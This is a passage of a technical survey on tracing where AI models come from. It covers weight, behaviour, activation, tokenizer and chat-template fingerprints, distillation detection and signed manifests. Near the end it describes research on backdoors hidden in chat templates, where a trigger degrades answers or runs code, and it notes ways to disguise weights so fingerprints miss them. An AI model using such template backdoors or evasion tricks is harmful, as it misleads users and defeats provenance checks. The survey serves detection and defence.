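| Norm and bias vectors | A tiny part of the weights | Lowest | Survives heavy training, according to Bin Adil and Aamir | Little effect if the vectors stay unrounded | Little effect if only matrix entries go to zero | Requires matching the layers |
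| Singular values of products (GhostSpec) | Attention weights | About two minutes on a graphics card for 8 billion weights | 0.95 for Llemma | No published result here | 0.965 with 70% removed; 0.89 for Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B | Yes, by matching layers in order |
| Subspace alignment | Weights of matching shape | Moderate; needs singular vectors | Falls as tuning increases, by design | Falls with severity | Falls with severity | No |
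| SeedPrints | A model that runs, with its internal outputs | High; many runs of both models | p = 0.002 for Code Llama | AUC 1.000 | No published result here | Possible in principle, since it uses only final outputs |

The signals that need little compute are enough for most ordinary cases, and an investigator can keep the compute-heavy ones for suspects that remain unclear. If the plain cosine is low but the singular values of the products match, someone has probably rearranged the weights. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports which signals matched so that users can spot this pattern, but they still have to rule out a harmless cause such as a format converter.

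## Fingerprints computed from a model's behaviour

A company may offer a model only through an online service and keep its weights private. An investigator who suspects that the service runs a renamed open-weight model then has to work from a behavioural profile, a record of how a model responds to a fixed set of inputs. Investigators can also use these profiles to compare models of different sizes and architectures, and the rearrangements that disguise a model's weights leave its answers unchanged. However, models can behave alike for reasons other than descent.

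Some methods need only the text or images that a model produces. Others need the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens, which some services reveal for the few most likely tokens. The most demanding methods use activations, the numbers that pass between the layers while the model runs, so they require the weights or the help of someone who has them.

### Text alone

Asking a model for its name isn't a reliable way to identify it. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64 per cent of new conversations. With a suitable system prompt (operator instructions that the user doesn't see), every substitute model in the study identified itself as the model it was replacing.

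Neutral questions work better. In *One Token Is Enough* (2026), 165 models behind online services answered ten short tasks in four languages, with a single token each time. Repeating a task gives a distribution of answers, and the distance between two models' distributions serves as the score. The survey took about 326,000 requests and cost under $35. At the threshold where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally common, each occurred 7.3 per cent of the time. That error rate is low enough to check whether a service still runs the model it advertises, but too high for a search, since a suspect compared with 165 unrelated models would match about a dozen of them.

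The survey found one flagship service, sold under a company's own brand, whose answers were indistinguishable from those of an open-weight Qwen model. But in 10 of 34 cases, two providers of nominally the same model differed at least as much as different models do. A mismatch with a stored profile is therefore weak evidence that a service runs a different model.

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a distance from population genetics to draw family trees of models. They treat each prompt as a gene and each continuation as a variant of that gene. The prompts are lines from mathematics and code datasets, cut off somewhere between the 20th and the 100th character. Each model continues 128 prompts 32 times, which makes 4,096 short queries. Only the first four characters of each continuation count, so models with different tokenizers remain comparable. If P₁(a|g) is the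 share of model 1's continuations of prompt g that begin with a, the similarity is

S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² · Σ P₂(a|g)²)

where each sum runs over all prompts and continuations. This is a cosine again, between tables of frequencies in place of weights. The distance is −log S, and a standard algorithm turns the distances into a tree.

Yax and colleagues applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models. It mostly grouped the models into the expected families, and its tree of five Mistral models had the same branches as the documented one. However, the algorithm produces a tree for any set of models, even unrelated ones. The trees also have no root, so they don't show which of two neighbours is the parent. Nor can they properly represent a merge with two parents.

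### The provenance tester

A tree leaves open how much similarity is enough to conclude that one model descends from another. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, answer this with a comparison group. Their tester, published in February 2025, takes a suspect g and a suspected parent f and works as follows:

1. Collect random prompts. The researchers had five commercial models write unfinished sentences of five to twenty words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". Prompts with an obvious continuation, like "To be or not to", are useless because nearly every model completes them in the same way.
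2. Record the most probable next token from f and from g on each prompt. The agreement μ is the share of prompts on which the two tokens are the same.
3. Measure g's agreement with several control models, which should resemble f in purpose but cannot be ancestors of g. This gives μ₁, μ₂, …, μₘ.
4. For each control, use a z-test to find out whether μ exceeds μᵢ by more than the luck of the prompts would explain.
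5. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest. The k-th must be no higher than 0.05/(m − k + 1), a rule called the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which allows for the number of tests. Report descent only if every comparison passes.

Suppose g agrees with f on 60 per cent of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 50 per cent. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000), or about 0.022, so f's lead is about 4.5 standard errors and easily passes the test. If there is no suspect, the tester picks the model most similar to g from a list of candidates and controls. If that model is a control, the tester stops. Otherwise, the tester tests the model's lead over all the others.

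Nikolić and colleagues built two benchmarks from popular models on the Hub. One has ten pre-trained models with one to four billion weights and 100 fine-tunes of them. The other has 57 pre-trained models, 383 derivatives and 148 models without a known relative, all with fewer than a billion weights. When the tester used 3,000 prompts per model, without a suspected parent to check, 90 to 95 per cent of the parents it reported were correct (its precision), and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the true parents (its recall).

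On the benchmark of small models, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 0.56 to 0.77 but lowered precision from 0.95 to 0.92. Precision fell because even a model with no parent on the list is slightly closer to one listed model than to the rest, and with enough prompts the test finds that small difference significant. The 5 per cent error level accounts only for chance variation in the prompts, not for error in the assumption that the closest model is an ancestor.

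The choice of controls matters just as much. With four controls chosen at random, precision fell to 55 per cent on the larger models and below 10 per cent on the small ones, which include specialised medical and coding models. Unrelated coding models will agree with each other more often than with a general model, so a test of a coding model needs coding models as controls. Even the full set of controls contained close pairs, such as two sizes of GPT-2 that agreed on 64 per cent of prompts.

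When the researchers specified a candidate parent in advance, precision was close to 100 per cent. But they chose the incorrect candidates at random, which made the test easier than a real dispute, where the other possible parent is often a close relative of the true one. They also did not test the method against people who deliberately change a model's answers to evade detection.

Nikolić and colleagues cut the 3,000 prompts to 500, with about the same accuracy, by choosing those on which the known models disagree most. However, the formal error guarantee no longer holds for prompts chosen this way.

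### Earlier turns in a conversation

All of these methods assume that a model answers in its own characteristic way in every context. But in November 2026, Tian showed that a language model takes on another model's textual fingerprint when it continues that model's conversation.

The study concerns dishonest resellers of access to commercial models, who could answer the first four turns of a conversation with the advertised model and pass the rest to a cheaper substitute, saving more than half the bill. Tian trained classifiers to recognise which model had written a reply and set the threshold to give a false-alarm rate of roughly 5 per cent. When a DeepSeek model replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the classifier caught 97 per cent of DeepSeek's replies if it had handled the whole conversation, but 72 per cent if it had taken over partway. For replacements of Claude Haiku, a smaller Anthropic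 model, the rate fell from 87 to 54 per cent. The drop was much smaller in other pairings, such as DeepSeek replacing OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, where detection fell from 98 to 92 per cent.

Tian traced the effect to style. Paraphrasing the earlier turns with another model removed much of the effect, and rewriting them in the style of a third model made the later replies more like that model's. Only 1.3 per cent of DeepSeek's eight-token sequences occurred in the earlier turns, so the substitute copied almost no wording. The effect was still present six turns after the handover.

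Long conversations also cause the opposite error, false alarms about honest services. Prompts with short random answers, such as "flip a coin", still exposed every substitute, but they also flagged genuine models. Google's Gemma-3-27B gave 3 as its "random digit" 94 per cent of the time in fresh conversations, but gave 7 in 77 per cent of long ones. When compared with answers from fresh conversations, every long session with the genuine Gemma was wrongly flagged as a substitute, as were 28 per cent of those with the genuine Claude Sonnet.

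Tian's remedy is to send the same conversation history to the official model several times and see how the suspect reply ranks among the results. With 16 reference calls over four turns, the test caught 81 per cent of substitutions and wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of honest sessions. A fingerprint database can't store a reference for every possible history, so whoever queries a suspect should start a new conversation under the same conditions as the stored profile. This isn't possible when the only evidence is text from somebody else's chat. A hidden system prompt may cause similar trouble. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, lists hidden system prompts, sampling settings, refusal policies and silent model updates among the things that disturb behavioural fingerprints.

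### Matching images to a registered generator

Released images alone can be enough to fingerprint an image generator. In *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (November 2026), Chen, Tan and colleagues match a set of 8 or 16 images to a gallery of registered generators. Their method, LineagePrint, passes each image through a network trained to tell real images from generated ones. It keeps only the combinations of features that separate the registered generators, averages them over the set, and finds the nearest stored average. Averaging removes much of the variation due to the images' content.

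LineagePrint traced 551 of 576 sets from lightly changed descendants and merges to the right base model, but only 1 of 360 from heavy style fine-tunes, such as models retrained to draw anime. Among distilled models, it correctly traced 96 per cent of sets from a reduced version of FLUX.1 but only 1 per cent of those from a faster version of Stable Diffusion 3.5. One excluded case, Playground v2, has the same architecture as Stable Diffusion XL, but its developer trained it from scratch. LineagePrint placed it as far from the Stable Diffusion XL family as from older families.

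Part of the signal comes from the decoder, the component that turns these generators' compressed version of the picture into pixels. When the researchers kept Stable Diffusion 1.5 but used the decoder of version 2.1, LineagePrint assigned all 24 sets to version 2.1. Generating images at a lower resolution than usual also led to wrong answers. The researchers therefore advise registries to store a separate fingerprint for each base model and resolution, and to record which decoder a model ships with.

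Uploading, resizing and compression also change images, so the threshold has to be set using images that went through the same processing. In a test with 29 unregistered generators, 2 per cent of image sets from registered generators raised a false alarm when the threshold was set this way. The rate rose to 35 per cent when unprocessed images were used to set it.

### Output probabilities and TokenPrint

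A single most probable token carries little information. A ranked list of likely tokens also shows which alternatives a model considers, and Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, build their fingerprint from such lists. Their 250 probes are unfinished statements in 13 areas, including common and obscure geography, code, mathematics, history and Chinese culture. "The capital of Burkina Faso is" is one of them. For each probe p, the fingerprint F(p) holds the 20 highest-ranked tokens, stored as text so that models with different tokenizers can be compared. The similarity of models a and b is the average Jaccard overlap, which is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on either:

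S(a, b) = average over p of |F_a(p) ∩ F_b(p)| / |F_a(p) ∪ F_b(p)|

Two lists that share 10 of their 20 tokens score 10/30, or 0.33. Some overlap comes from common words that any model might rank highly. Wu and colleagues estimate this overlap by comparing model a's list for one probe with model b's list for a different probe, and then subtract the result.

The main measurements use activations from two layers before the end, converted into token scores with the model's own output matrix, so they require access to the model's weights. The final output separates model families slightly better. The chance that a pair of models from the same group scores higher than a pair from different groups was 0.90 at the final output and 0.86 at the earlier layer. It was 0.87 with only the top five output tokens, so a service that returns a short ranked list would be enough. Changing the temperature, a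 setting that makes answers more or less random, doesn't alter the ranking.

Wu and colleagues calibrated the score on 32 open-weight models with documented relationships. The resulting ladder shows what to expect from each kind of relation:

| How the two models are related | Average overlap | After subtracting chance overlap | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights, trained on the same text | 0.48 | 0.35 | 3 |
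| A fine-tune and its known base | 0.39 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Two sizes from one model group | 0.38 | 0.28 | 36 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.37 | 0.25 | 30 |
| No known relation | 0.22 | 0.17 | 418 |

Each of the three pairs in the fine-tuning row matches a Qwen or Llama model with a version that DeepSeek trained on text from R1, and their scores range from 0.29 to 0.57. An ordinary chat version stays much closer to its base model; the one for Qwen2.5-32B scores 0.81.

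Rounding the weights to 8 bits left an overlap of 0.92 with the original, and rounding to 4 bits left 0.82 or 0.85 depending on the model. The 4-bit copy of one Qwen chat model was thus only slightly closer to its original than Qwen2.5-32B is to its own chat version. At that level of overlap, TokenPrint can't reliably tell a compressed copy from a fine-tune.

The researchers then used TokenPrint to look up the origin of five R1 distillations among 33 candidates:

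| Distilled model | Base it started from | Most similar candidate | Rank of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | 2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 |

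The true base came first or second every time. In the 7B case, TokenPrint correctly picked the mathematics version of Qwen, where guessing from the tokenizer and size would have given the wrong model. These results identify the weights each student started from, but not the teacher, R1, which wasn't among the candidates. When the researchers removed the true base from the list, a model from the same developer came first in all five cases, so a top result that looks confident may be only a relative of an unregistered parent.

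VAIL's fingerprint also starts from output scores but reduces them further. As Chang and colleagues describe it, the method runs a model on fixed input tokens, uses the resulting scores to derive a linear approximation of what the model computes, and keeps the magnitudes of that approximation's eigenvalues as a vector. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a linear map stretches a direction that it doesn't turn. Comparing two models' vectors gives a similarity between 0 and 1. VAIL's catalogue held 1,159 models in July 2026. In a joint study of NVIDIA and Qwen models, VAIL's results matched the documented base weights, as did those of Cisco's weight signals. Chang and colleagues treat a high score as evidence of descent, not proof.

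### Internal activations

An investigator who has the weights can also compare two models' internal activations. The internal dimensions of unrelated models don't correspond, and models of different widths have different numbers of them, so Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, compare relations between texts instead. They run both models on the same 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions with true and false answers, and record the activations at one layer. For each model, they then compute a 200 × 200 table of how similarly it represents each pair of samples. Cisco's EAS signal applies the same idea to tokens.

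If X and Y hold the activations of the two models, one row per sample, the tables are K_X = XXᵀ and K_Y = YYᵀ. The similarity, called centred kernel alignment (CKA), is

CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) · HSIC(Y, Y))

with HSIC(X, Y) = tr(K_X H K_Y H) / (m − 1)². Here m is the number of samples, tr adds up the diagonal entries, and H is a matrix that subtracts averages. CKA is in effect the cosine between the two centred tables. Reordering or rescaling a model's internal dimensions leaves the score unchanged, and pruned models of a smaller width pose no problem.

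Derivatives of Llama 2, including Code Llama and a 4-bit copy, had an average similarity of 0.96 to their parent, while unrelated models averaged 0.24. Zhang and colleagues report that the method also still worked after further training on up to 700 billion tokens, removal of up to 90 per cent of the weights, merging, and deliberate rearrangement.

Choosing among close relatives is harder. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) includes a new test of REEF on 22 suspects, with the true parents' siblings left among the candidates. REEF ranked the true parent first for 15 suspects and in the top three for 21. An investigator could use REEF to find the right family, then compare weights directly to choose the parent.

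Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, compute a fingerprint from the activations behind a model's refusal of harmful requests. They run the model on about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts and average the last-token activations within each group. For each layer, the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the refusal vector. They average these vectors over the middle layers and rescale the result to get one vector for the whole model.

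Xu and Sheng compress the vector into a 512-bit code with a technique called SimHash. Each bit records which side of a random plane the vector lies on. The codes of two vectors separated by an angle θ differ in a fraction θ/π of their bits on average, so counting the differing bits gives an estimate of the angle. They rescale the result so that unrelated models score about 0 and identical ones score 1.

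A test in February 2026 compared the codes of 76 derivatives (quantized copies, LoRA adapters, fine-tunes and merges) with those of six base families and identified the right family every time. The task was easier than the perfect score suggests. Several of the base models differ in width (2,048 for Gemma-2B, 3,072 for Phi-3-mini and 3,584 for Qwen2.5-7B), so the configuration file alone would rule out many wrong answers. A separate comparison of eight independently trained models gave similarities near zero.

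Pruning and distillation weaken the signal. When the researchers compared codes, a pruned Llama model scored only 0.08 to 0.16 against other derivatives of the same base. They suggest treating anything below about 0.2 as unknown, which would include this model. Removing a model's refusals reduced the similarity of the full vectors to about 0.5, still well above the level for unrelated models. Xu and Sheng see this drop as a useful sign that someone has tampered with the safety training.

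Despite the word "behavioral" in the title, the method needs internal activations, so it can't identify a model behind an ordinary online service. It is also easier to evade than REEF. Someone could reorder a model's embedding dimensions without changing its answers. This would reorder the refusal vector in the same way, and the new vector's cosine similarity with the original would probably fall to near zero.

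### Why shared training data can imitate descent

The highest average in the TokenPrint ladder is for three sizes of Pythia, which have no weights in common. Pythia is a research series whose developers trained every size on the same text in the same order. Wu and colleagues checked whether the common developer or tokenizer could explain the similarity by comparing Pythia with models that other projects had trained on the same collection of text, the Pile. Cerebras-GPT, which comes from another company and uses another tokenizer, scored 0.35 after the correction for chance. RWKV, which isn't a transformer, scored 0.43, as high as the Pythia models scored against each other. Pairs without a documented relationship scored 0.15.

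The resemblance appears very early in training. Two Pythia models already had a corrected overlap of 0.25 after 0.7 per cent of their training. At that point, the correct answer was among the top 20 tokens for only 2 per cent of the factual probes, so similar competence does not explain the resemblance.

OpenAI's GPT-2 and Meta's OPT have separate weights but learned from overlapping web text. They score 0.40, about the same as the average for the R1 distillations and their true bases, so an investigator can't use a score at that level to establish that one model was derived from another. Wu and colleagues state this limit as a small theorem that if two different histories can produce the same outputs, no score computed from those outputs can distinguish the histories.

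The theorem is correct, but not every high score is ambiguous. The most similar Pythia pair in the calibration pool scored 0.51, well below the 0.81 between Qwen2.5-32B and its chat version. Scores around 0.8 are therefore strong evidence of inherited weights among the models tested so far, while scores around 0.4 could have either cause. Most heavily modified derivatives will fall in the ambiguous range, and these are the models for which investigators most need an answer.

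### Can behaviour reveal distillation?

A general similarity score detects distillation poorly, even though behaviour is the natural place to look for it, since distillation passes on no weights. R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had the same teacher but different bases, and their TokenPrint overlap is 0.24, hardly more than the 0.22 average for models without a documented relationship.

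Wu and colleagues also tried to identify the teacher directly. They used DeepSeek-V3, a close relative of R1, as the teacher, sampled its answers through DeepSeek's online service, and counted how often 13 smaller models gave the same first token. The distilled students agreed with it on 77 to 85 per cent of the probes. Two Qwen3 models that aren't R1 distillations reached 86 per cent, and InternLM, from another Chinese developer, reached 85, so the agreement rate did not distinguish the students as a group.

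Comparing a student with its own base was more informative. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 69 per cent of the probes, while the R1 distillation of Llama-3.1-8B agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 79 per cent. Distillation would be expected to produce this ten-point increase, but the result comes from a single pair, and other training on similar text might have caused it.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) bases its method on this kind of comparison. It uses the student's base model as the reference, so habits the student already had don't count as evidence about the teacher. The controlled tests began with 24 students, built from four bases, three teachers and two sets of prompts. The researchers kept only the 19 that had improved on their base, so the tests don't cover weak or failed distillation. They also applied the method to public models, including six R1 distillations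 and a coding model that had learned from several teachers, so no single teacher is the right answer for it.

The method depends on knowing the base model, and a publisher who hides the teacher may well hide the base too. If the student started from a known open-weight model, a fingerprint of its weights can identify the base before the search for the teacher begins. This step isn't possible for a student trained from scratch on a teacher's text, because it has no base model.

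Someone also has to list the possible teachers. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025), which covers image classifiers and image generators, compares the student's outputs with those of each candidate and picks the candidate with the highest score. This rule always picks a teacher, even when the real one is missing from the list or the student had no teacher, so a practical tool would need a way to return no match.

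A developer who prepares in advance has a better chance of detecting students of its model. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) slightly alter the teacher's choice of words to favour tokens that a stand-in model predicts will leave a detectable trace in any student. Despite the title, this is a watermark, because the developer plants it. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports a detector that caught 96 to 100 per cent of the students of each of four watermarked teachers, at a 5 per cent false-alarm level. A broader test covered 24 student designs, using one particular watermark setting and a much stricter false-alarm level of 0.1 per cent. The detector caught 45 per cent in that test, compared with 1.3 per cent for an earlier method. These methods do not help with text that a teacher produced before its developer added a watermark.

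## File hashes, tokenizers and chat templates

An investigator can check the hashes of a repository's files and read the small files that set out the model's dimensions, vocabulary and conversation format. This takes far less time and hardware than reading billions of weights or running the model on thousands of prompts. It can settle the simplest cases and produce a list of possible ancestors for the harder ones.

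### Exact copies

SHA-256, the usual hash function for this purpose, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash, written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Two different files could in theory share a hash, but the chance of a single match among six million different files is about 10⁻⁶⁴. Files with equal hashes can therefore be treated as identical, even if their names differ.

Unequal hashes don't show how similar two files are, because changing one bit of the input flips about half of the output bits. The words "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single bit, yet their hashes begin with 2cf24dba and 185f8db3.

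Even so, *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) found 1,182,818 duplicates by hashing all 5,688,779 model files then on the Hub. A third of all repositories contained at least one duplicate. Many users had re-uploaded popular models such as Llama 2 and Mistral-7B.

Finding such copies doesn't require downloading them. The Hub stores large files separately and leaves a pointer in the repository, a small text file containing the large file's SHA-256 hash and size. *The Global Registry of Model Provenance*, from SHA-Index, describes how this volunteer project reads the hashes from the pointers and looks them up in a public index. Hugging Face has replaced its old storage system, Git LFS, with Xet, but its *Xet History & Overview* confirms that the new pointers still include the SHA-256 hash. Hugging Face offered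 no public search by hash when users asked for one in the forum thread *Model File Lookup by SHA256 Hash*.

If several repositories hold the same file, SHA-Index treats the one with the earliest timestamp as the original source. This default is sensible but can credit the wrong party. A developer may have released the model on another site first, or deleted the original repository and created a new one after others had copied it.

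Hashing each matrix separately, as Wang, Lan and colleagues do, partly fixes the fragility of file hashes. Unchanged matrices still match if a publisher edits the file's header, splits the weights into a different number of files or retrains only some layers. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same technique to avoid storing a matrix twice. An exact match between two large trained matrices is about the strongest evidence of copying there is. Matches between matrices or vectors filled with a constant don't count, since two unrelated models can both have a scaling vector made up entirely of ones. Like file hashing, this method fails after ordinary full fine-tuning, which changes every matrix a little.

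### Signed manifests

A hash identifies a file but not its publisher. A signed manifest links the two. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which the publisher lists every file in the release with its hash and signs the list with a private key. A recipient recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. One signature can cover the weights, configuration and tokenizer together. NVIDIA signs each model version this way.

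A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed exactly these files. It may not identify the holder, because the format also accepts self-signed certificates and bare keys, which anyone can create.

A signature also doesn't reveal an undeclared parent. Someone who renames another developer's model can sign the copy, and the signature will verify. Some formats can record a model's parent, but they rely on the signer to declare it. The *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* from C2PA, a standards body for signed records of origin, recommends listing the base model and the fine-tuning data as "ingredients" of a fine-tuned model. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Linee guida G7 12 maggio 2026 trasparenza componenti sistemi di IA* (2026) proposes a voluntary inventory for AI systems that includes each model's hash and lineage and the signature of the inventory's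 author.

In March 2026, Lan and colleagues found usable base-model metadata in only 25.8 per cent of the Hub's 2,751,212 repositories. They also noted that users often copy metadata from other repositories. Signing copied metadata protects it from tampering but doesn't correct any mistakes in it.

Signatures are more useful for the reference entries in a fingerprint database. If a developer signs its releases, the operator can check that a model's stored fingerprint was computed from the developer's own files and not from an altered upload.

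### Tokenizers and configurations

Fine-tuners usually keep the parent's tokenizer, so comparing tokenizers can help trace a model's ancestry. The simplest comparison is the Jaccard overlap of the two vocabularies, the same measure that TokenPrint applies to lists of likely tokens. If a maker adds 4,000 tokens to a vocabulary of 32,000, the overlap is 32,000/36,000, or 0.89. If the maker adds 96,000, it falls to 0.25, even though the child still has every token of the parent. The share of the smaller vocabulary that the larger one contains is therefore a useful measure, since it is 100 per cent in both cases. An investigator can also check whether the shared tokens have the same ID numbers, since a maker who renumbers tokens has to rearrange the embedding matrix to match.

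Merge rules are more distinctive than individual tokens. Many tokenizers start from single characters or bytes and join them in a fixed order, for example "t" and "h" into "th", then "th" and "e" into "the". The developer derives the list of these rules from a body of text. Two English tokenizers will probably both contain "the", but the order of their tens of thousands of joins will differ if their developers used different text. A long identical list shows that the tokenizers have a common source.

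Added tokens can narrow the search within a family. If an unknown model has the standard Qwen vocabulary plus the same dozen unusual added tokens as one fine-tune, that fine-tune is a good candidate for an intermediate parent.

A shared tokenizer does not establish descent, since a developer can train new weights with an existing tokenizer. Cisco's tool reports a tokenizer score, three quarters of which comes from vocabulary overlap, but does not use it in the verdict. Help Net Security reports that in Cisco's tests, the tool never falsely matched unrelated models with the same tokenizer. One of its four errors was a missed match between a model and its parent. The model's maker had changed the tokenizer by rebuilding the vocabulary for further training on specialised text.

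The configuration file has the same limitation. Many developers use the same building blocks, and Cisco itself notes that a configuration can't show whether someone copied the weights or trained them independently. Wang, Lan and colleagues found, for example, that Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 have almost identical architectures but unrelated weights.

Cisco's tool can reach its strongest verdict from the configuration alone. It first looks for an exact match of architecture, then for a match of family and dimensions. If either test succeeds, it reports a "Confirmed Match", and the weight signals don't affect the result. Such matches take milliseconds, but a model trained from scratch with a published configuration could also get a confirmed match. The tool did separate OpenLLaMA from Llama 2, presumably because some setting in their configurations differs. A user should still compare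 the weights before treating a structural match as proof of descent.

### Reading a template diff

The chat template reflects more of its developers' choices than the configuration does. It is a small program, usually written in Jinja2. Google's Gemma 4 template is about 250 lines long, according to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF*. A GGUF file stores the template in its metadata, and some models have several templates, such as a separate one for calling tools.

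Here is a template for an imaginary model called Heron. Tags with percent signs contain instructions, double braces insert a value, and tags with hash signs are comments. The rest is text that goes to the model. Square brackets stand in for the special markers that real models use.

```
{# Heron chat format #}
{% if messages[0].role != 'system' %}
[system] You are Heron, a helpful assistant.
{% endif %}
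{% if heron_date %}
[date] {{ heron_date }}
{% endif %}
{% for m in messages %}
[{{ m.role }}] {{ m.content }}
{% endfor %}
[assistant]
```

Another publisher releases a model called Orion with this template:

```
{%if messages[0]["role"] != "system"%}
[system] You are Orion, a legal assistant.
{%endif%}
{%if heron_date%}
[date] {{heron_date}}
{%endif%}
{%if tools%}
[tools] {{tools|tojson}}
{%endif%}
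{%for m in messages%}
[{{m["role"]}}] {{m["content"]}}
{%endfor%}
{%if not think%}
[mode] Answer without reasoning.
{%endif%}
[assistant]
```

A plain line-by-line comparison finds only the last line in common, because Orion's publisher used different spacing and quotation marks. To normalize the templates, the investigator removes comments and rewrites every tag in one style. Text outside the tags has to stay as it is, including its spaces and line breaks, because it reaches the model. The diff of the normalized versions is much clearer:

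```
  {% if messages[0].role != 'system' %}
- [system] You are Heron, a helpful assistant.
+ [system] You are Orion, a legal assistant.
  {% endif %}
  {% if heron_date %}
  [date] {{ heron_date }}
  {% endif %}
+ {% if tools %}
+ [tools] {{ tools | tojson }}
+ {% endif %}
  {% for m in messages %}
  [{{ m.role }}] {{ m.content }}
  {% endfor %}
+ {% if not think %}
+ [mode] Answer without reasoning.
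+ {% endif %}
  [assistant]
```

Nine of Heron's ten lines survive. The diff gives an investigator several leads:

- The default system prompt has changed. The new one gives the product's name and suggests a legal use, so the publisher may have fine-tuned the model on legal text.
- The template now has a format for tools. The publisher may have trained the model to call them, or may only have wanted the file to work with a particular program.
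- There is a switch for reasoning, which suggests that the model can answer with or without it.
- The variable heron_date still has the original model's name. Orion's publisher had no reason to invent that name, so this is the best clue to the parent.

All of these are leads about the template, whose history can differ from that of the weights. A publisher could put Heron's template on a model with no Heron weights, perhaps because the fine-tuning data used Heron's format.

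A limited search found no study that measures how often template diffs identify the right parent, but the available counts suggest how far a match can narrow the search. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) counted 3,130 distinct templates in about 180,000 GGUF repositories in April 2026, an average of one template for every 58 repositories. Matching a rare template could cut the list of candidates to a handful, while matching the standard template of a popular family would barely shorten it.

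Templates also spread through documentation. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time*, a Splunk survey of GGUF files using data from January 2026, found five distinct tool templates and matched all of them to the published format for the model Hermes-3. Two publishers who copied the same documentation would have the same template even if neither model descended from the other.

### Same weights, different behaviour

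A chat template can change a model's behavior without changing its weights. *As a Language Model* (2026) describes a harmless case in which switching the template on or off changes how a model talks about itself.

Someone can also alter a chat template maliciously. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, a conference version of Fogel and colleagues' research, reports tests of altered templates on 18 models from seven families. When a chosen trigger appeared in the input, average factual accuracy fell from 90 to 15 per cent. The researchers measured no loss of accuracy when the trigger was absent. Hugging Face's automated security scans did not flag the altered files.

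Surveys of real files have found few such cases. Hodgkinson compared the templates inside GGUF files with those displayed in their repositories and found only harmless differences, mostly because publishers were targeting different software. *Canary*, an anonymous audit of more than 130,000 templates, flagged 24 as malicious. Twenty tried to run code on the user's machine, and the other four changed the model's answers without running any code. *Canary* reports no false positives but calls its tool's findings "review prompts, not verdicts". The one example it quotes may well be an experiment, since it comes from a repository with "test" in its name.

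The simplest check is to compare a downloaded template with the original developer's. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this, but they warn that it would raise too many false alarms at scale, because organisations routinely add their own system prompts and safety rules. Those harmless edits are useful for tracing ancestry. In a November talk for OWASP (2026), a software-security organisation, Fogel and Hofman said they had proposed treating the template as a separate component, with its own hash and signature, in CycloneDX, a standard for software inventories.

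A registry that records only weight data would not show changes to a model's other files, such as its chat template. Cisco's fingerprint files store weight signals and have no field for a template, according to the dataset card on Hugging Face. If someone added a malicious template to a copy of a known model without changing the weights, the copy would therefore have the same entry as the original.

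### Storing template variants

Adding templates to a fingerprint database would take little space or bandwidth. Hodgkinson read the metadata of each GGUF file by downloading only about the first 20 megabytes. For each checkpoint, a database could then store:

1. the template itself, with a hash of the exact text, to find unedited copies;
2. a hash of the normalized version, to find copies with only cosmetic changes;
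3. the cluster of similar templates it belongs to;
4. its diff from the closest official template.

The choice of normalization strongly affects the number of variants. Hodgkinson reduced some 156,000 GGUF files to about 50 templates worth inspecting, far fewer than the 3,130 that Fogel and colleagues counted three months later. Keeping each template's exact text lets the operator redo the normalization if the rules prove too strict or too loose.

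The operator can cluster templates by comparing their normalized lines. Heron and Orion share nine of their 17 distinct lines, so their Jaccard overlap is only 0.53. But Orion contains 90 per cent of Heron's lines, which better reflects an edit that mostly added lines. The operator should give little weight to lines that appear in almost every template, such as the one that closes an "if" block, and a lot of weight to lines with unusual variable names.

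The database should store the chat template and the weight fingerprint as separate fields in each checkpoint's record. If the weights match a known release exactly but the template doesn't, the publisher has repackaged the model, and a security team can start by comparing the two templates. If an unfamiliar model has a rare template from a known family, the investigator can start the weight comparison with that family.

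## Working out how a model was modified

Once an investigator knows a model's parent, they can subtract the parent's weights from the model's and study the weight delta D. Its pattern often shows what kind of modification was made and sometimes the settings used, such as the rank of a LoRA or the proportions of a merge, but it shows much less about what the model learned.

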